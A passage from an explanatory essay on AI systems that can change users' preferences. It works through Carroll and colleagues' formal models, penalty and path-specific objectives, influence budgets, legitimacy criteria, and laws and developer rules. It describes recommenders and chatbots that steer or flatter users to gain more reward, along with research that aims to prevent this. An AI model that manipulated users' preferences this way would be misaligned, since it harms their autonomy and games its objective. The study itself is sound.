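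A defender of idealisation could say that these order effects are errors an ideal reasoner would avoid. The claim is plausible if the last experience has more influence only because it is fresh. Averaging the two results would then correct for the effect, although in this example the average is 0.5, where she began. The claim is less plausible if the first experience changed what she was able to notice in the second. People who learn to read music hear things in a recital that they couldn't hear before, and it would be odd to call this an error.

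Rosati also asks why a person should defer to someone so unlike her. An adviser who had lived every life the violinist could lead might be weary, detached or fond of things that mean nothing to her. If the violinist recognised nothing of herself in this adviser, she might reasonably treat the advice as a knowledgeable stranger's. One could idealise her less and add only the information and experience that she would accept as relevant. But then her present values would affect what is added, and the steered violinist may not accept the same information and experience as her earlier self would have.

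This brings back the original question, because someone has to decide which self to idealise. If the January violinist and the December violinist would reach the same conclusion after careful reflection, that would be strong evidence for it, and it would matter much less who had steered her in between. But even after reflecting with full knowledge of the quartet and the platform, the January violinist might still rate the quartet higher and the December violinist the platform.

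Joe Carlsmith argues that disagreement between a person's possible idealised selves is a general problem for theories that define her values by what she would want after reflection. Ways of idealising her differ in what she learns and in what order, whom she talks to, and how much she may change. If they lead to different values, something has to determine which one counts. Her actual attitudes may not determine this, and if one appeals to her idealised attitudes about how to reflect, the same choice arises again, because those attitudes also depend on how she is idealised.

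One response is to trust idealisation only where all the reasonable procedures agree, much as Yudkowsky's proposal relies on agreement between people's wishes. This could still settle many cases. Nearly any careful procedure would probably lead to the conclusion that Lonnie should not drink the milk and that the violinist should not build her life around automated accounts. Where the procedures disagree, Carlsmith thinks that a person may have to choose, and that this choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them. But the violinist would choose which kind of reflection to trust using the values she has by then, including any that the platform gave her.

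## Rules for AI systems that can change their users' preferences

Philosophers can leave open which of a person's selves should judge her life, but the designer of a recommender has to give the software a score to maximise. Suppose the violinist's platform has two options for the next ten months. It can keep showing her chamber music, which leaves her as she is and gives her a satisfaction of 5 each month. Or it can show her clips about building an audience. These bore her for two months, when her satisfaction is only 1, but by the third month she has come to want an audience, and from then on she gets 8. The totals are

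leave her as she is: 10 × 5 = 50,

change her: 2 × 1 + 8 × 8 = 66.

A system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs will change her preferences. By her original preferences, the new life is worth only 1 a month, or 10 in total, but the system stops using those preferences once she no longer has them.

### A model in which the judge can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of such cases. AI researchers usually describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and it never changes.

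Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, with probability

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

To apply the model to the violinist, we also need to know what her new preferences would say about her old life. Suppose they rate it at 3 a month:

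| | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 1 |
| New preferences | 3 | 8 |

Over ten months, leaving her alone scores 50 and the change scores 10 by her original preferences, but by her new ones they score 30 and 80. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Better measurement wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since the model already assumes the designer knows all these preferences and how they change.

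In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The researchers point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The same numbers could describe a child who dislikes her first two months of violin lessons and loves the next eight, and most people would approve of the lessons. The right objective may therefore depend on facts that the numbers don't include.

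### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. If the violinist would not have changed without the system, they give these results:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Leave her | Change her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has in each month | 50 | 66 |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 50 | 80 |
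| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | 50 | 10 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had in each month without the system | 50 | 10 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has in each month, if the system doesn't affect how they develop | 50 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for this month only | 5 | 1 |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | 50 or 30 | 10 or 80 |
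| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Allowed | Forbidden |

Two of these objectives, real-time reward and final reward, favour the change outright, and both resemble existing practice. Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because the violinist, once changed, rates her two boring months at 8 as well. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over a long period roughly follow real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since an answer can win a comparison by influencing the person who makes it.

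Initial reward protects the violinist here, but only because the platform recorded her preferences before they changed. If it had first recorded them a year later, initial reward would favour the new life by 80 to 30. If she then began to drift back to chamber music, the system would be rewarded for steering her towards audiences again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking her again every few months might not help, because once the system has locked in her preferences, she would sincerely ask for more of the same.

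Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. His initial preferences imply that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes.

Natural shifts reward allows for preference changes that would happen anyway. If the violinist would have come to want an audience after five months without the platform, the best plan would be five months of chamber music followed by five of audience clips, for a total of 5 × 5 + 5 × 8 = 65. But this objective doesn't reward a system for improving on the course she would have taken alone, which is much of the point of a tutor or a therapist. It also fails to protect the reluctant poet if his ambition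 would have lasted. Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids any influence on how preferences develop, which leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples.

A myopic system leaves the violinist alone because it never looks beyond the first dull month. If a real-time system plans h months ahead, where h is at least 2, leaving her alone is worth 5h and changing her is worth

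2 + 8 × (h − 2) = 8h − 14.

The change yields more reward once h is above 14/3, so a system that plans four months ahead leaves her preferences alone and one that plans five months ahead changes them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than any average the system could achieve without it, a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

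Planning over a shorter period isn't a reliable safeguard either. If the violinist's original preferences had rated the clips at 6, a system that looked only one month ahead would have shown them at once and changed her preferences as a side effect. Short-term planning also favors clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly to avoid clickbait.

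ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a policy π only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the preferences in θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. Changing the violinist fails, because her original preferences give it 10 and inaction 50. Lessons with a good coach would pass if her original preferences rated them at 6 a month and the new ones at 4, since 60 is more than 50 and 40 is more than 30.

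But if she would rate the lessons at 2 a month under the new preferences, that rating would rule them out, even if taking the lessons would ensure that she never acquired those preferences. This seems too cautious. Pettigrew's method avoids the problem by ignoring selves who would never exist, but it no longer guarantees that no possible self is worse off. Kanwal and Tran similarly object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice.

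Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The possibility of failure is still a problem for a designer who wants one rule for millions of users.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

A designer might instead keep the usual objective and make it costly to change people. This is the approach of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of past use to predict how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score the recommender as

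engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by baseline preferences,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses. The baseline preferences are those the person would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random.

Suppose the violinist would have stayed the same with a random feed. If the two weights add up to w, leaving her alone scores 50 + 50w and changing her scores 66 + 10w, so the system leaves her alone when w is above 0.4. But if the new life gave her 20 a month instead of 8, changing her would score 162 + 10w, and the system would leave her alone only if w were above 2.8. A fixed penalty therefore gives the least protection when the system has the most to gain from changing someone.

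The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. Over ten steps, the average engagement was:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender shifted users' tastes to make them more predictable, then showed them content that had almost no value by their original standards. Adding the penalty kept its recommendations much closer to what those standards favoured. Engagement fell by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight but a company might be unwilling to accept.

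The penalised recommender did well on the measures it was trained to maximise, so the result shows that the training works but not that these are the right measures. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term system would gain from changing users. When they used the learned model to evaluate recommenders, it ranked them in the right order but overestimated the unpenalised long-term one, giving it a total score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. This error would be dangerous if a company used a fixed threshold to decide which recommenders were safe.

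The method also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A feed that introduced the violinist to a composer she came to love would incur the same kind of penalty as one that made her crave attention. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution, because they think designers can identify some safe changes but can't list them all.

### Removing the incentive to change people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an AI system's incentive to change people without penalising change itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy for a system to manipulate it harmfully. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the system gains nothing by changing that part.

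They illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him. A robot with the new objective goes the long way, because its score is calculated as if he were still standing on the path. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because the new objective does not make it ignore a change it did not seek.

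If the violinist's preferences are the delicate part, the system scores the audience clips as if she would never come to like them. The clips get 10 and the chamber music gets 50, so the system shows her chamber music and doesn't try to change her preferences. If her friends later persuade her to want an audience, the system can start showing her the clips. This is an advantage over initial reward, which would keep serving her old tastes.

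But a system with no incentive to change its user's preferences can still change them. If the violinist's original preferences rated the clips at 6 a month, the system would choose them by 60 to 50 without counting any change in her, and the clips would still change her. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter influences from many directions and can think critically.

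Their own simulation was not stable in this sense. It used the news service that Krueger and colleagues had designed, in which readers become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the change in readers' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the preferences still drifted, as they did even when a program chose articles at random. If real users respond the same way, designers will have to limit a recommender's effects as well as its incentives.

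Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, the researchers protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a company may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. The regretful violinist might disagree, since she most wants to lose the habit of opening the app.

### Limits on how far people move

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on the amount. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at time t. The influence of a policy π is the distance d between her expected preferences under π and under a baseline policy π₀:

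Δ_t = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀]).

They limit the sum of these distances to a budget B, and each distance to a maximum δ:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ for every t.

Suppose we measure the violinist's interest in audiences from 0 to 1, with B = 2 and δ = 0.3. If the platform raises her interest by 0.2 in the first month and it stays there, the sum over ten months is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the platform only just complies.

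Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast a user's preferences change, but the formula only limits how far those preferences may be from the baseline at any time. A user could move that whole distance overnight. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's distance from the baseline with the previous month's.

The first limit penalises lasting changes more than brief ones, and lasting changes include most of what people hope to gain from education. Over twenty months, the lasting change of 0.2 would use up 4 and break the budget. An obsession that raised her interest by 0.29 for six months and then vanished would use up only 1.74. Limits based on expected preferences can also miss large changes. If a policy were equally likely to make her love audiences or despise them, her expected preferences might not move at all.

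Kanwal and Tran combine these limits with other constraints. One concerns reflective endorsement, which they judge by the person's final preferences, so the steered violinist would pass, as she would under final reward. Another limits conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. This would count against whatever made the regretful violinist miserable, but a system could also satisfy it by making her stop minding. They also want systems to avoid worsening people's factual errors and to preserve people's options when it is unclear what they want. These last two constraints seem particularly useful because they don't require deciding which self is right.

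### Letting users say how they may change

The violinist might prefer to set the limits herself by writing down, before she joins, how her wants are allowed to change. Researchers call preferences about preferences meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express these directly, because its reward functions evaluate actions and states of the world but not changes from one set of preferences to another. They suggest that evaluating those changes too could help capture whether an influence is legitimate.

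For example, her objection to being changed by selected praise could carry a penalty of 30, while coming to want an audience through playing for people would carry none. If each route would otherwise be worth 66, selected praise is worth only 36, which is less than the 50 she gets from staying as she is, so the system would not use it. It could still help her find people to play for. None of the other rules separates the two routes, because they depend only on how far her preferences move and not on what moved them.

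The difficulty is that her meta-preferences can change as well. Suppose the platform could spend an extra month, also worth 1, persuading her that everyone needs encouragement, after which she assigned the praise a cost of only 5. The total would be

3 × 1 + 7 × 8 − 5 = 54,

and the system would again gain by changing her. A designer could prevent this by fixing her meta-preferences at the start, but she might have good reasons to revise them. A cooling-off period might be a reasonable compromise. She could loosen her limits whenever she liked, but the change would take effect only after some weeks away from the messages that might have prompted it.

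### Who chooses the baseline

Several of these rules compare a person with who she would have become under different circumstances. Whether a system complies can depend on which circumstances are used as the baseline, and nobody has found a neutral choice.

A random feed is easy to simulate, but few people would choose to use one. Carroll and colleagues use it to approximate an ideal in which users could see all the available content and direct their own development. In their simulation, a random feed also changed people's tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as its baseline. They also warn that minimal intervention is a poor standard when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence, because helping them would then count as excessive influence.

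If the company chooses the baseline, it has an interest in a permissive one. It might compare each version of its product with the last one. If the rule allowed each yearly release to move users' preferences by 0.1, five releases could move them by 0.5 without any of them breaking the rule. A fixed starting date would prevent this, but after ten years it would also hold people to outdated tastes.

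Users could choose their own baseline, but the steered violinist would now choose one in which she already wants an audience. It seems best for an outside body to set a default before a product is released and to let users choose a stricter one. This would prevent the people who profit from a change from deciding how to measure it, though the baseline still wouldn't be neutral.

### Legitimate change

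In a series of posts called *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new value is good. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes counts against rules that keep people as they are.

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender fills their feed with it. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, because Daniel directed the process and could have stopped or redirected it at any point. She finds Finley's case unclear, since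 nobody coerced them, but they also didn't set out to change.

This explains the clear cases well. It also gives designers practical steps, such as making an influence visible and easy to stop. But the steered violinist could have closed her account at any time that year, and she didn't want to, partly because of the messages. Being able to stop an influence protects people only while they might still want to stop it, so a designer would also have to ask whether the system was weakening that desire.

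One reader objected that some acceptable changes can't be interrupted, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. Ammann accepted that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, for example, unless people could back out. But she thinks the risks of giving up the standard are much worse.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll and Franklin, argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target for alignment because they leave out much of what people mean by their values. They proposed that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected could negotiate. People already judge teachers this way. A good violin teacher changes what her pupils want, and people judge her by whether she is honest, whether she listens,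 and whether she is trying to teach her pupils or win their admiration. They don't calculate whether the pupils' earlier or later selves are more satisfied.

Negotiating standards for acceptable influence avoids having to choose whether a user's earlier or later self should judge a change in preferences. Most people may rely on such standards to help each other without a theory of changing preferences. But the standards for teachers developed over centuries, whereas chatbots are new and act as teacher, friend and salesman in the same conversation. The technology may also have already changed the values of the people negotiating the standards.

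### Laws and developers' rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

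Neither ban is about preference change as such. The law is better suited to cases like a chatbot tricking someone out of her savings. If selected praise led the violinist to resign from her quartet, her resignation could count as the decision the law requires. But a regulator would also have to show that the praise was manipulative or deceptive, that it impaired her judgment, that she would otherwise have stayed, and that leaving did her significant harm or was likely to. Such harm would be hard to show if she was earning a living and said she had never been happier. A slow change in what millions of people care about might never produce an identifiable decision.

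Developers' own rules can cover subtler influence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should not encourage people to rely on it when doing so isn't in their genuine interest. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This test works well when the person would reach the same judgment before and after months of use. If their judgment would change, the rule needs a further way to decide which judgment counts.

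Under the constitution, it is also a sign that something has gone wrong if Claude influences someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This is close to Colburn's idea that a person can learn how an authentic preference arose and still hold it. It would count against secretly selecting messages to keep someone posting.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. Steering of this kind breaks the rule even if the user later endorses the result. But the "thinking partners" that Rahman and colleagues tested had similar instructions and still briefly shifted people's answers. To catch that kind of influence, a developer would have to measure the assistant's effect on users as well as check what it was trying to do.
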